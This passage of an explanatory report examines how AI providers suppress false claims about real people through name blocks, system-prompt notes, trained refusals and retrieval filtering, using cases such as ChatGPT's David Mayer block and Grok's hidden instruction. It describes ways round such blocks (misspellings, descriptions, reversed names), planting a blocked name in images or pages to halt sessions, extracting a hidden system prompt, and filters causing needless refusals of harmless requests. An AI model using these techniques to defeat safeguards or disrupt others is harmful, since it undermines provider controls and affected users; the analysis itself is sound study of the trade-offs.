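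The statement refers to a "tool", but in Zittrain's account a person checks names and decides what to block. OpenAI may have used both methods. It is also unclear what the mistake was. The tool may have flagged the name without any request to protect it, or one David Mayer may have made a valid request that the software then applied to everyone with that name.

### How long the list was, and whether it still exists

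Users found these six names by trying people who had been in the news. If OpenAI had blocked the name of a private person such as Holmen, hardly anyone would have thought to try it. OpenAI's "tiny number" is the only estimate of the total, and nobody outside the company can check it. Search engines are somewhat more open. Zittrain's centre runs Lumen, a public database of changes made to Google Search in response to copyright and some other legal demands. He argues that AI companies should disclose their interventions too, because those interventions can involve social and moral judgments.

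It is unclear which blocks remain in 2026. The New York Times found in December 2024 that the names of Hood, Turley, Zittrain and Faber still produced the error, and Ars Technica included Scorza in its list of such names that month. The latest known test, from April 2025, covers only Turley. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, asked ChatGPT "Who is Jonathan Turley?" several times and always received the old error message, word for word.

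The group took this as a sign of political bias, because ChatGPT answered at length about Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher whom Turley has often criticised. The comparison is weak evidence of bias, because Jankowicz was not on the list and Zittrain, whom conservatives do not champion, was. The test does show that the patch, which OpenAI had described as due for replacement, was still running more than two years after it was written. There seems to be no published check of the full list since then, and OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's models several times. The list may still be in place, but it would have been easy to delete.

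### Meta and Robby Starbuck

Meta had a similar dispute with Robby Starbuck before he sued Google. In August 2024 he learned that Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, was linking him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck says he was at home in Tennessee that day. He alerted Meta and, when the false claims continued, sued the company in a Delaware court in April 2025.

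According to his complaint, Meta eventually removed his name from the assistant's written answers. People who asked about him got only a message that Meta AI could not help with the request. He alleges that the assistant's voice feature kept making the accusation.

It is hard to tell from this account what kind of block Meta used. ChatGPT's filter let an answer begin and then cut it off. A reply that declines the whole request could come from a similar filter that waits until the answer is complete, or equally from a check on the user's question that stops the model before it starts writing. Either kind of block could explain the trouble with the voice feature if Meta had applied it only to text.

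Soon after Starbuck filed the suit, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised on X and acknowledged that the fix had not addressed the underlying problem. OpenAI has never been as direct about its own list. Kaplan did not explain what the underlying problem was, but if the written block did not change the model's weights, the model could still produce the accusation wherever the block did not apply. Meta and Starbuck settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI.

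## What a name block misses and whom else it silences

A name block is a very simple classifier that sorts the assistant's replies into those it withholds and those it lets through. The person who complained wants it to withhold the replies that make the false claim about them, but it checks only for the name. It therefore withholds many harmless replies that contain the name and lets through some false ones that don't.

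Two standard measures describe these errors. Precision is the share of withheld replies that made the false claim. Recall measures what share of the replies that made the false claim were withheld.

Take an invented example. In one year, an assistant writes 1,000 replies that contain the name of a man who complained. Five of them falsely claim that he went to prison for bribery, and the other 995 are harmless. Three more replies make the same claim without using his name, by calling him the former finance chief of a certain company. The block withholds all 1,000 replies with the name in them and none of the other three:

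$$\text{precision} = \frac{5}{1000} = 0.5\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{5}{5+3} = 62.5\%$$

The block withholds 199 harmless replies for every false one it stops, and three of the eight false replies still reach users. Anyone who tests the block by asking about the man by name will conclude it works perfectly.

A block's precision, meaning the share of withheld replies that would have been false, depends heavily on whose name it is. Hardly anyone else is called Arve Hjalmar Holmen, and before his case became news, an assistant had almost no reason to mention him unless someone asked who he was. If it usually answered with a murder story, most of the replies a block withheld would have been false. Turley comments on the law for a living, so most replies that name him are probably about his columns and court cases. With a name as common as David Mayer, most of the withheld replies may be about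 someone else.

### Harmless replies that a block stops

Ars Technica pointed out that hundreds or even thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and all of them would have had trouble using ChatGPT while the block was in place. The name alone could make a request fail, even if the user wasn't asking about a particular person. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. A letter, guest list or bibliography containing the name would fail in the same way. The late theatre historian David Mayer, already the victim of a watch-list mix-up, may have been affected by a second error of this kind.

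Long documents are particularly likely to trigger a name block, because a single mention is enough. The decision on ChatGPT by Italy's Garante per la protezione dei dati personali opens with a list of the officials who attended the meeting, including Guido Scorza. If a user had asked ChatGPT to translate the decision while his name was blocked, the translation would probably have stopped in the first paragraph. Ars Technica likewise expected ChatGPT to be unable to answer questions about its article on the blocked names, since the article contains them.

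ChatGPT's name block made these unintended refusals more disruptive than necessary, because it deleted the partial answer and left the conversation unusable. A provider could instead withhold one reply, explain that it contains a restricted name and let the user carry on. The teacher could then remove the pupil's name from the list and try again.

A name block also makes the blocked person less visible. Neither Turley nor Zittrain asked for one. Turley describes the apparent logic as "there is no false story if there is no discussion of the individual", and asks whether people should have a right to be known as well as a right to be forgotten. He concedes that he is still visible on other sites and through other systems.

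In *I Have Been Un-personed by ChatGPT*, the cartoonist Ted Rall reports that the question "Who is Ted Rall?" produced the usual error message. When he asked whether there were any left-wing political cartoonists named Ted, ChatGPT began "Yes, there are left-wing cartoonists" and then broke off with the same error. A filter on replies behaves this way, and the interrupted reply is much better evidence of a block on his name than the chatbot conversation he quoted elsewhere.

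Rall then asked about his own work without using his name. ChatGPT credited his 1995 Robert F. Kennedy award to Jeff MacNelly and his 2000 award to Doug Marlette, left him out of the finalists for the 1996 Pulitzer Prize, and attributed his book *Revenge of the Latchkey Kids* to the children's author Janet Tashjian. These may have been ordinary model errors, but a block on Rall's name would tend to produce the same result even if the model usually generated the right answer. If the model correctly names Rall as the author nine times out of ten, the filter stops those nine answers and passes the tenth, so every answer that reaches a user is wrong. A block meant to prevent false statements about one person can therefore raise the share of false statements that users see, including some about other people.

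Rall worried about his sales because ChatGPT had 200 million weekly users at the time. The block probably did less damage than one might expect from that number, because most searches happened elsewhere. Rall's *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies* cites a projection that ChatGPT would reach 1% of the search market that year, which would leave him findable through the other 99%. Far more people now ask an assistant first, so the same block would hurt his sales more today.

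### Using a block against other people

Outsiders can also exploit a name block to stop the assistant by putting a blocked name in material it reads. The assistant may then repeat the name and trigger the filter. Riley Goodside, who worked on prompts at the AI company Scale AI, showed in 2024 that an image containing the name David Mayer could interrupt a ChatGPT session. Ars Technica noted that the user might have no idea why the session had stopped.

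Ars Technica also predicted that a website owner could keep ChatGPT from processing a page by putting a listed name on it. This would not always work. A filter that checks only replies would not block a summary that leaves out the name. A request to quote or translate the page would be more likely to fail. An assistant that works through hundreds of documents on its own is more exposed than a chatbot answering one question, because a single match could end the whole job.

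A provider has a reason to keep its list of blocked names secret, apart from the privacy of the people on it, because troublemakers could pick names to use from a full public list. Zittrain wants companies to disclose such interventions, and a provider could publish the number of names and the reasons for adding them without much risk.

### False claims that get through

In *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024), Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, and Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expect name filters to block both too much and too little. Simple filters look for an exact match of the full name, while more sophisticated ones also recognise other ways of referring to the person. Binns and Edwards expect even the sophisticated filters to make mistakes.

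A block that looks for an exact match misses common variations of a name. A user may misspell the name, and the model may copy the misspelling. When Felton (2024) reported on the error in *ChatGPT Won't Say The Name "David Mayer"*, ChatGPT would readily write "David Meyer". Languages such as Polish add endings to names, so a Polish sentence about Brian Hood may contain "Briana Hooda", and Russian uses a different alphabet. The provider can add variants to the list, but each one may also be somebody else's name.

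Descriptions are harder to block. "The mayor who went to prison over the banknote scandal" identifies Hood to anyone who knows the region, without using any part of his name. Adding "mayor" or "banknote" to the list would stop far too many unrelated replies.

A filter's effectiveness also depends on whether it reads the question or the reply. A clickbait website quoted Binns himself on robots and emotions in an article about whether an AI-generated Hagrid could replace the actor Robbie Coltrane in future Harry Potter films. The article placed him at Cambridge, although he works at Oxford, and he did not recall ever speaking to the site. Binns and Edwards assume, admittedly without proof, that a language model wrote the quotation. If so, whoever used the model had probably asked about Harry Potter and never typed Binns's name, so a filter on questions would have found nothing to match.

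A filter on replies has the opposite weakness. If a user asks about Hood by name and the model answers "He spent 30 months in jail", the filter misses the claim because the reply doesn't contain his name. Yet 404 Media found that typing a listed name anywhere in a message ended the chat. OpenAI may have checked questions as well, or ChatGPT's replies may nearly always have repeated the name. The second explanation seems likelier, since Zittrain's "banana" request worked and is hard to make without typing the name.

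Alexander Hanff, a privacy campaigner, objected to this kind of fix in 2023. After discovering that ChatGPT's answers described him as dead, he asked OpenAI to erase his data. By his account, OpenAI put a filter on his name that stopped ChatGPT from responding to prompts about him. Hanff thought this fell so far short of erasure that he demanded the deletion of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Binns and Edwards agree with him that filtering prompts for his name "will not do". An engineer can try every possible query on a database to find those that return the false record, but a language model accepts any text, and a small change in wording can produce quite a different answer.

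A name block works only in the products where the provider installs it. OpenAI's did not cover its interface for developers, nor, reportedly, did Meta's cover its voice feature. Robby Starbuck's complaint in *Starbuck v Meta* (2025) alleges that the false story about him had become worse by the time the voice feature repeated it, though no court tested this claim.

These accidental failures probably matter more to the person who complained than deliberate workarounds do. Someone who works around a block knows that the provider has restricted the name and has some reason to distrust the answer, though they could still publish a screenshot of it. An employer who misspells an applicant's name gets the false claim with no warning.

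### From the name to the statement

A provider can reduce the collateral refusals by withholding a reply only if the name appears with words on a certain topic, such as "murder" or "prison". This would work for Holmen, who has no real connection with any crime. It would do little for Hood or Bernklau, because true accounts of their work contain the same words as the false ones. A filter for bribery words, for example, would block both the false accusation against Hood and the true statement that he reported the bribery and others faced charges.

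The narrowest rule withholds only the specific false statement about the specific person. To apply it, the provider needs a record of the claim and the facts that contradict it. A second model then reads each reply and makes two judgements.

A second model that checks a reply first has to identify whom the reply is about. Binns and Edwards mention an assistant that attributed a convicted terrorist's acts to a technology expert with the same name, Jeffrey Battle. A block on "Jeffrey Battle" would silence true statements about both men. The second model could instead look for details such as a profession, a birthplace or a date. For instance, "Müller" in a sentence about a goal may refer to either of two famous German footballers, and the previous sentence may show which. If the reply gives no such details, both the model and the reader have to guess.

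The checker then has to determine whether the reply makes the claim. The sentence "ChatGPT falsely said that Hood went to prison" is true and clears him, but a careless checker would withhold it because it contains nearly every word of the accusation. The checker would also have to recognise the accusation in other wordings and languages.

A rule this narrow could have dealt with Schrems's date of birth, which OpenAI reportedly said it could not block without blocking everything else about him. The checker would compare any date of birth given for him with the correct one and leave the rest of the reply alone. OpenAI would have to keep the correct date on file. For people like Holmen, it would have to keep a file of false accusations, which would do a lot of harm if it leaked.

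Binns and Edwards suggest that a second model could also check whether each prompt is likely to draw out personal data. The software could then warn the user, ask for a different wording or rephrase the prompt. This would cover people who have never complained. But it would also affect many legitimate questions about people, and it would have missed the prompt that probably led to the Binns quotation.

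The next table applies three rules to the invented example. For the second rule, 200 of the 995 harmless replies contain a listed crime word, and one of the five false replies contains none. For the third, a second model reads only the replies that contain the name. It misses one false reply in five and wrongly stops 5% of the harmless ones.

| What triggers the rule | Harmless replies withheld | False replies caught, out of 8 | Precision | Recall |
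|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name | 995 | 5 | 0.5% | 62.5% |
| The name and a crime word | 200 | 4 | 2% | 50% |
| The name, then a second model's judgement | 50 | 4 | 7% | 50% |

The second model releases about 945 harmless replies but also lets through one more false accusation. Its precision is still poor, because false replies are so rare that false alarms far outnumber them, even at a low false-alarm rate.

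None of the three rules catches replies that describe the man without naming him. To catch those, the second model would have to read everything the assistant writes. If the assistant wrote a million replies in the same year, a checker with a 5% false-alarm rate would withhold 50,000 harmless replies because of one man. To withhold only 50, it could raise no more than one false alarm per 20,000 replies. That standard is easier to meet on unrelated subjects, since a checker is unlikely to mistake a cake recipe for an accusation of bribery, but it is demanding for replies about crime and business.

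### How accurate the checkers are

Researchers have tested many programs that look for false statements, but not on accusations against real people. *HalluDetect* (2025) compares several of these programs on chatbot conversations about legal matters, with human reviewers judging the results.

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM2.1 | 28% | 98% |
| LettuceDetect | 31% | 97% |
| HalluDetect, using Llama 3.1 | 55% | 81% |
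| HalluDetect, using GPT-4o mini | 54% | 94% |

The two older programs caught almost all the false claims, but roughly seven in ten of their alarms were false. Their designers built them for single questions and answers, and they wrongly flagged suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks as false claims. HalluDetect filters out such sentences first, but nearly half of its alarms were still false.

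*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (November 2026) reports a similar result from a medical test. It describes four versions of a system that checks individual claims in answers about heart disease. Each version flagged between 141 and 157 claims. In the best one, reviewers confirmed 50.6% of the flagged claims as real errors, and the system caught 47 of the 59 faulty entries. Splitting the guidelines into smaller pieces had caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Precision rose only after the researchers also restricted the search to the relevant sections, which removed passages that matched the wording but came from the wrong context. A checker for claims about people has much the same problem with passages that match the name but describe someone else.

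If a provider sets a checker to catch more false claims, it will also flag more true ones. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of detectors for medical errors, found that precision fell as recall rose from 50% to 90%. At 90% recall, precision was still close to 74% for two of the four models tested, but it was lower for Llama 3.1. The detectors also transferred badly to other questions. One for Llama 3.1 scored 0.859 on the question set used to train it and 0.630 on another medical set. A detector that does well on medicine may therefore be of little use for catching false claims that someone was convicted of a crime.

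General-purpose models are not necessarily good at detecting false replies without special preparation. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested six models on replies from real conversations and called the results unsatisfactory. The weakest, Mistral-7B, found only 28% of the false replies. Larger models generally did better. All six are small or dated, and a current model would probably do much better, but it would cost more per reply.

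These figures may also make the provider's task look harder than it is. The programs had to find any error, without knowing what it would be. After a correction request, the provider knows the claim and the person, and comparing a reply with one known statement is easier. However, the share of false replies in such tests makes the task look easier than it is, because errors were far more common there than in the invented example, where they make up 0.5% of the replies with the name. Nobody seems to have published a test of checkers on known false claims about named people.

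Another obstacle is that programs that check claims are too slow and need too much computing power to use while the model is writing. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) explains that they have to wait for complete sentences and extract the claims from them. The researchers built a faster detector that checks only details such as names, dates and citations as they appear. In a trial, they used it to make the system decline to answer when the risk of an invention was high. They say the detector needs more work before anyone can rely on it. It might notice a wrong birthday for Schrems or the nonexistent newspaper article about Turley. It is less suited to errors about someone's role, like the one about Hood, because every name in the answer may be real.

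*HalluGuard* (2026) instead generates ten answers to each question. Scoring them takes less than a millisecond, and most of the computation goes into generating the extra answers. The researchers also compared detectors under a limit of 5% false alarms, the same rate as in the invented example, and two of the competing methods found noticeably fewer errors under that limit.

A provider can avoid most of this expense by running the checker only on the few replies that contain a listed name, as in the third rule in the table. Replies that describe a person without naming them would still get through, as they do now.

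### The case for the crude block

Given these numbers, OpenAI's use of a plain list is understandable, since Hood and the Italian regulator had each given it only a few weeks. A list is quick to set up, and checking a reply against it takes almost no computation.

The block also reliably stops any reply that contains the exact name, whatever the claim and however the user argues. Even a request to reverse "reyam divad", which gives "david mayer", failed. The best medical checker, by contrast, missed 12 of 59 faulty entries. Someone whom an assistant keeps accusing of murder may reasonably prefer a block to a checker that catches four out of five accusations. They can also test the block themselves in a few seconds, while measuring a checker's error rate takes hundreds of trials.

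Techdirt accepts that a list may be the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats but calls it "hardly sustainable, scalable or (importantly), sensible". Ordinary software can search a text for millions of names at once, so the problem with scale is the collateral refusals. Binns and Edwards note that Google processed about three million right-to-be-forgotten requests in the first five years. If assistants received even a small fraction of that number and answered each with a name block, they would be unable to use most common names and could hardly discuss the news.

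A block is a sensible emergency measure for a rare name and a grave accusation, provided that the person agrees to it and the provider replaces it once something more precise is available. Providers have little incentive to replace it, since the complaints stop and the people who lose out seldom know why. According to a reader's comment under Techdirt's article, Google removed the "gorilla" label from its image recognition after the system applied it to a Black couple, and still had not restored it years later.

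## Instructions to the model and trained refusals

A separate program enforces a name block, so the block works whatever the model writes. The provider can also rely on the model itself, by adding a line about the person to the system prompt or by training the model to admit when it does not know who someone is. Both methods can be more selective than a list of names, because a language model responds to the meaning of a sentence as well as its letters, but they fail whenever the model does not behave as intended.

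### Facts added to the system prompt

The model processes the system prompt together with the user's question, so adding a fact to the prompt makes answers that agree with it more likely without changing the model's weights. For Holmen, the prompt might include the sentence "Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a private individual whom nobody has accused of a crime."

No published prompt seems to contain such a line about a private person, but Anthropic has used one for a public fact. Anthropic's *System Prompts* reproduces the instructions for Claude's website and mobile apps. The October 2025 prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 states that "Donald Trump won the presidency over Kamala Harris" in November 2024 and gives the date of his inauguration. Under the prompt, Claude may mention this only if someone asks about the election.

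Haiku 4.5 had reliable training data up to the end of January 2025, almost three months after the vote, so the data probably included the result. But most of the text about the election was presumably written before anyone knew who would win. The same problem affects a person who has just been acquitted, because most articles about them still describe the charges.

Anthropic included the note in some Claude prompts and left it out of others. A prompt that leaked in May 2025 already contained it, according to HOLO's *Leaked System Prompt Shows How Anthropic Guides Its LLM* (2025). The note is missing from the January 2026 prompt for Opus 4.5, present in the one for Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and missing again twelve days later for Sonnet 4.6. Newer training data may have made it unnecessary. By the 2026 midterms, Anthropic was also using more than 600 questions to test whether Claude searched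 the web when users asked about elections. Still, someone has to copy a correction into each new prompt for it to stay in effect.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Claude's answers with and without the note. The case is also about the easiest possible, since one sentence is enough to settle it.

The prompts for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 contain an instruction that is closer to a correction request. It directs Claude to recommend another eating-disorder helpline "instead of NEDA, because NEDA has been permanently disconnected". This presumably refers to the helpline of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, but read literally it implies that the whole charity is defunct. Employees who write corrections can introduce new errors about the people and organisations concerned.

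Anthropic wrote a more careful notice for Claude Opus 5, which Willison (2026) quoted in August. It covers the suspension of two Claude models in June 2026 under US export controls. The notice gives the dates, links to Anthropic's statement and states that the model has no other information about these events, which happened after its training data ended. It tells Claude to confirm the suspension if a user asks, and to look for newer information when it can search. A correction about a person could follow the same pattern. A dated note with a source causes fewer problems when it goes out of date than a bare assertion does, though it takes up several sentences.

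Anthropic applies these prompts only in its own apps, so other companies' products built on Claude would lack the line about Holmen. Even in the apps, "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations", according to the October 2025 prompt for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's software can insert a reminder when a conversation gets long.

### The instruction to Grok

In February 2025, users of xAI's assistant Grok 3 found a line in its instructions telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owns xAI. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, confirmed the line and said an employee had added it without asking anyone. He said Musk was not involved. The week before, Grok had named both men when users asked who might deserve the death penalty, according to The Independent.

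This line, one of Grok's search instructions, required the model to disregard some of the pages it found. Unlike Anthropic's election note, it supplied no facts.

Babuschkin said xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, and TechCrunch (2025) found that by the morning of Sunday 23 February Grok was naming Trump again in answers about misinformation. Grok 3 had come out only the week before, so the line can hardly have affected it for more than a few days.

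There is little evidence of the line's effect. TechCrunch reproduced the omission once, which makes it plausible that a single line can change an answer, but finding out how often this one did would have taken dozens of attempts in several wordings. The line also did not correct a falsehood. TechCrunch notes that Trump and Musk have both repeatedly spread demonstrably untrue claims. A provider can use the same method to suppress a false claim that Holmen committed murder or accurate criticism of the provider's own owner, and the omission would look much the same to users in both cases.

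They found out this time because, according to eWeek, a user told Grok to print all the instructions it followed when answering "Who is the biggest disinformation spreader on X?", and the line was on the list. Babuschkin said xAI deliberately leaves its prompts open to users. However, the prompt also told Grok never to display these instructions (The Decoder, 2025), although a direct request was enough to get round this. Babuschkin explained the rule as a precaution against the text slipping into answers by accident.

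In July 2025 xAI added a much broader instruction, to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Users then complained of a general shift to the right, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) describes in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. Complaints are weak evidence of a shift, but a rule about all news media will probably affect many more answers than a rule about two men. A general one-sentence rule against accusing people of crimes would probably also affect many answers. It would cover Holmen and everyone in his position, but it would also make the assistant reluctant to discuss people whom courts have convicted.

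### Why a list of names scales badly

The Claude prompt that leaked in 2025 was about 10,000 words long. If each correction took 30 words, corrections for 1,000 people would take 30,000 words, three times the length of that prompt. The model would have to process them in every conversation, including those unrelated to any of these people. Corrections for Google's three million right-to-be-forgotten requests would take 90 million words, which is probably far more than any model on the market accepts.

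Quality would likely suffer well before that. A prompt that mentions hundreds of people alongside crimes they did not commit gives the model many names and crimes to mix up. Anthropic evidently thought Claude might bring up even a single note where it didn't belong, since it told Claude to mention the election only when relevant.

The obvious improvement is to add a person's note only when the question contains their name. Anthropic already has the means to do this, because its software sends Claude reminders when a classifier flags a user's message. None of the six reminders named in its prompts concerns an individual. Notes added this way would keep the prompt short, but they would not help when the user never types the name, as probably happened with the quotation attributed to Binns in an article about Harry Potter.

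They would also reduce the damage from a leak. People can discover a name block only by guessing names one at a time, whereas a user who extracts a prompt gets every name in it. Holmen, unlike Musk and Trump, has privacy to lose, and a line such as "Do not say that Holmen killed his sons" would put his name next to the accusation for anyone who obtained the prompt. Anthropic publishes its current and past prompts for the consumer apps, a practice that Willison (2026) praises. A company with that policy would have to either publish the names of people who complained or leave out the kind of intervention that outsiders most want to check. Neutral wording helps a little, because an instruction to state nothing about Holmen's life without a source would reveal that he was on the list but not why.

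### Training a model to say it does not know

A developer can train a model to decline by giving it questions it tends to get wrong, paired with answers such as "I don't have information about this person". Google did something similar for Gemma 2, as did Meta for Llama 3.1. The training can work on names outside the training examples only if the model has some internal signal of whether it knows facts about the person.

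In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such a sign in small versions of both. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got everything wrong.

While a model processes a name, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this list into many components, few of which are active at any moment. For each component they worked out how often it was active at the end of an unknown name and at the end of a known one, and took the difference:

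$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

A component that was active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. Some components were active almost exclusively on one group, and this held across all four kinds of name. "LeBron James" activated a component for familiar names. The made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated one for unfamiliar names. A misspelling that gets past a name block might therefore make a model of this kind more cautious.

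The researchers then altered the signal, adding a multiple of a component's direction *d* to the model's internal numbers *x*:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

On 100 questions about unknown names, turning up the "unfamiliar" component made the smallest Gemma 2 model decline almost every time. The model even declined to discuss a well-known basketball player. Turning up the "familiar" component reduced refusals slightly, and the model invented details about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

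These changes were large, about twice the size of the values already there, so they show what the signal can do but not how much it normally matters. A second experiment gives better evidence. Ferrando and colleagues altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce the "unfamiliar" signal, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the larger models. The components came from the base model, before any training in how to decline, which suggests that the later training taught the model to use a signal it already had.

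*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Declining is roughly the model's default, and signals for familiar names switch it off. The model declined to say what sport an invented "Michael Batkin" played, but when the researchers activated the familiarity signals, it said he played chess. When they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. This probably happened because his name was familiar enough to switch off the default, but the model could not recall any of his papers, so it gave a plausible title.

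This would explain many false claims about people who are only somewhat well known. Hood's name may have appeared in a model's training data often enough for the model to answer, even if it hadn't learned reliably what he did. The signal seems to track whether the name is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether the model has the particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues left out every name that fell between known and unknown, so their experiment provides little evidence about these half-familiar cases. Holmen's case fits this explanation less well, because ChatGPT answered even though his name should have been unfamiliar.

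### Fewer false answers, more refusals

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its small models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave two percentage points fewer right answers and 49 points fewer wrong ones. These are different models, so training to decline may not explain the whole difference. The newer one was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered. The 2026 figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 cover only questions that the models failed to get right, so they don't show how many right answers each model lost by declining to answer.

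Models can refuse too often. Ferrando and colleagues had to drop basketball players from one of their tests because an older small Gemma model declined almost every question about them. In that test they found a component that was more active before wrong answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, they could use its activity to identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A provider that relied on a signal this weak would block many true answers along with the false ones.

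Kalai and colleagues propose making the trade explicit in grading. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold that the question states. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A provider could use 0.99 for accusations of crime, so that one false accusation would cancel out 99 correct statements. The assistant would then decline more questions about real convictions, particularly obscure ones. The method also depends on the model's confidence being about right, and it would not protect Hood from a model that was confident he had gone to prison.

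### Training aimed at one person

A provider could train a model to decline questions about Holmen alone by writing several hundred such questions, in different wordings and languages, and pairing each with a reply that the model has no reliable information about him. It would also have to include questions about other people with normal answers, or the model might start declining to discuss Norwegians in general. No provider seems to have said publicly that it has done this for anyone.

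Anthropic's experience with broader training gives reason for caution about trained refusals. Alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends, "often generalizes poorly", according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Holmen needs only a narrow change, but training could tie the refusal to the form of the training questions. The model would then decline "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" and still tell the murder story to someone who asks for a list of Norwegian criminal cases. Lindsey's remark is about character, not facts about individuals, so we can't use it to estimate how likely this is. It is still a reason not to assume that a refusal learned in one setting will carry over to others.

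Some targeted training does work beyond the conditions it was developed in. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also reduced the misbehaviour on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents could measure their progress because public benchmarks for these failures already existed.

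Unsupported accusations against real people could be another such category, once somebody builds the benchmark Magnussen and Böhme called for. Training against the whole category looks more promising than training for one name, and it would also help people who have never complained. It would make a false accusation against Holmen less likely but would not rule one out.

If a provider did train a refusal for his name, it could test the result with wordings and languages left out of the training, and with questions about namesakes and other people from Trondheim. It would probably have to repeat the training and the tests for later models.

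## Filtering and correcting what the assistant retrieves

A provider has to repeat targeted training for each new model, but it can at any time change what an assistant reads before answering, and it can keep that change when it releases a new model. Web search probably stopped the false murder story about Holmen, but it introduces false claims about other people.

On 28 August 2026, a colleague told a German doctor what Google produced when someone searched for his name and "Freistellung" (suspension from duties). The doctor had been a professor and chief physician at a university hospital until June. According to Schebitz (2026) in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, AI Mode, the part of Google Search that writes its own answers, generated an account in which he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job and received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion, followed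 by a six-figure severance payment. These events apparently concerned another former senior employee of the same hospital. The newspaper articles that Google linked as sources did not mention the doctor's name.

### From the search to the answer

Products differ in the details, but retrieval usually works like this:

1. The software turns the user's question into one or more searches, sometimes adding words the user never typed.
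2. A search engine compares them with its index of web pages and ranks the results.
3. The software picks passages from the best pages, because whole pages would often be too long.
4. It gives the model these passages together with the question and instructions for summarising.
5. The model writes its answer word by word, as always, and the software attaches links to the pages.

LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, describes Google's AI answers similarly in a trademark case about perfume imitations. It adds that Google generates new text for every search, so repeating a search may produce a different answer.

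The ranking helps explain how an article about one man can end up in an answer about another. Many systems represent the search and each passage as lists of numbers, *q* and *d*, arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. They then score each passage by

$$\text{score} = \frac{q \cdot d}{|q|\,|d|}$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. Two are enough to show the problem, one for how much a text concerns the doctor and one for how much it concerns misconduct at work. The values here are invented.

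| Text | Doctor | Misconduct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search: his name and "suspension" | 1 | 1 | |
| His page on the hospital's website | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| An article on the other man, without names | 0.4 | 1 | 0.92 |
| A statement that nobody ever suspended the doctor | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The article gets 0.4 in the first column because it mentions the right hospital and a senior physician, which is enough to outrank the doctor's own page. The question names a chief physician and the article describes an unnamed one, and the model treats them as the same person. German newspapers often leave out defendants' names, which may be why the article had a missing name for the model to fill in. Google has not explained what happened in this case, so this is only the most likely account.

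### Where a provider can intervene

**Dropping a source.** The provider can stop the model from retrieving a page. In the doctor's case, a filter for pages containing his name would have missed the articles, which didn't mention it. Google would have had to identify them one by one and exclude them only from searches for his name, so that people asking about the real case could still find accurate reports. Search engines already limit removals to name searches when they grant right-to-be-forgotten requests. The model might still retrieve the same story from other newspapers or from articles published later.

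A provider can also filter too much. If nothing about a person is left, the model can rely only on its weights, which seem to be the source of Holmen's story. The provider should therefore instruct the model to decline to answer when the search finds nothing useful.

Google could suppress the AI answer and show only its ordinary list of links when someone searches for the doctor. This causes much less unintended harm than ChatGPT's name block, because the user still gets something useful. An assistant that only talks, or one working through a task on its own, has no list of links to fall back on.

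The provider has to suppress the answer for a broad enough range of searches. Suppressing it only for the doctor's name plus "Freistellung" would not have been enough, because other search terms brought up similar texts, according to Pfitzer's *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (2026). Suppressing it for every search that contains his name would have covered those, but it would also have removed summaries of his research. Even then, someone could ask which chief physician the hospital had suspended, and the model might give his name.

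**Adding a correct source.** The provider could make sure that the model always reads a correct source, such as a court's acquittal or a statement from the hospital. The statement ranks first in the table above, but only because it mentions both the doctor and the accusation. An ordinary page about his work would not be enough, so he would have to publish a denial of a crime that only an AI assistant had accused him of.

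The answer can still be wrong. The software may pick a passage that leaves out the decisive sentence. The model may blend two accurate passages into one false statement, as it seems to have done in the doctor's case. The model's weights also influence every word, so an association from training can override the retrieved text. If a question assumes guilt, the answer is more likely to confirm it.

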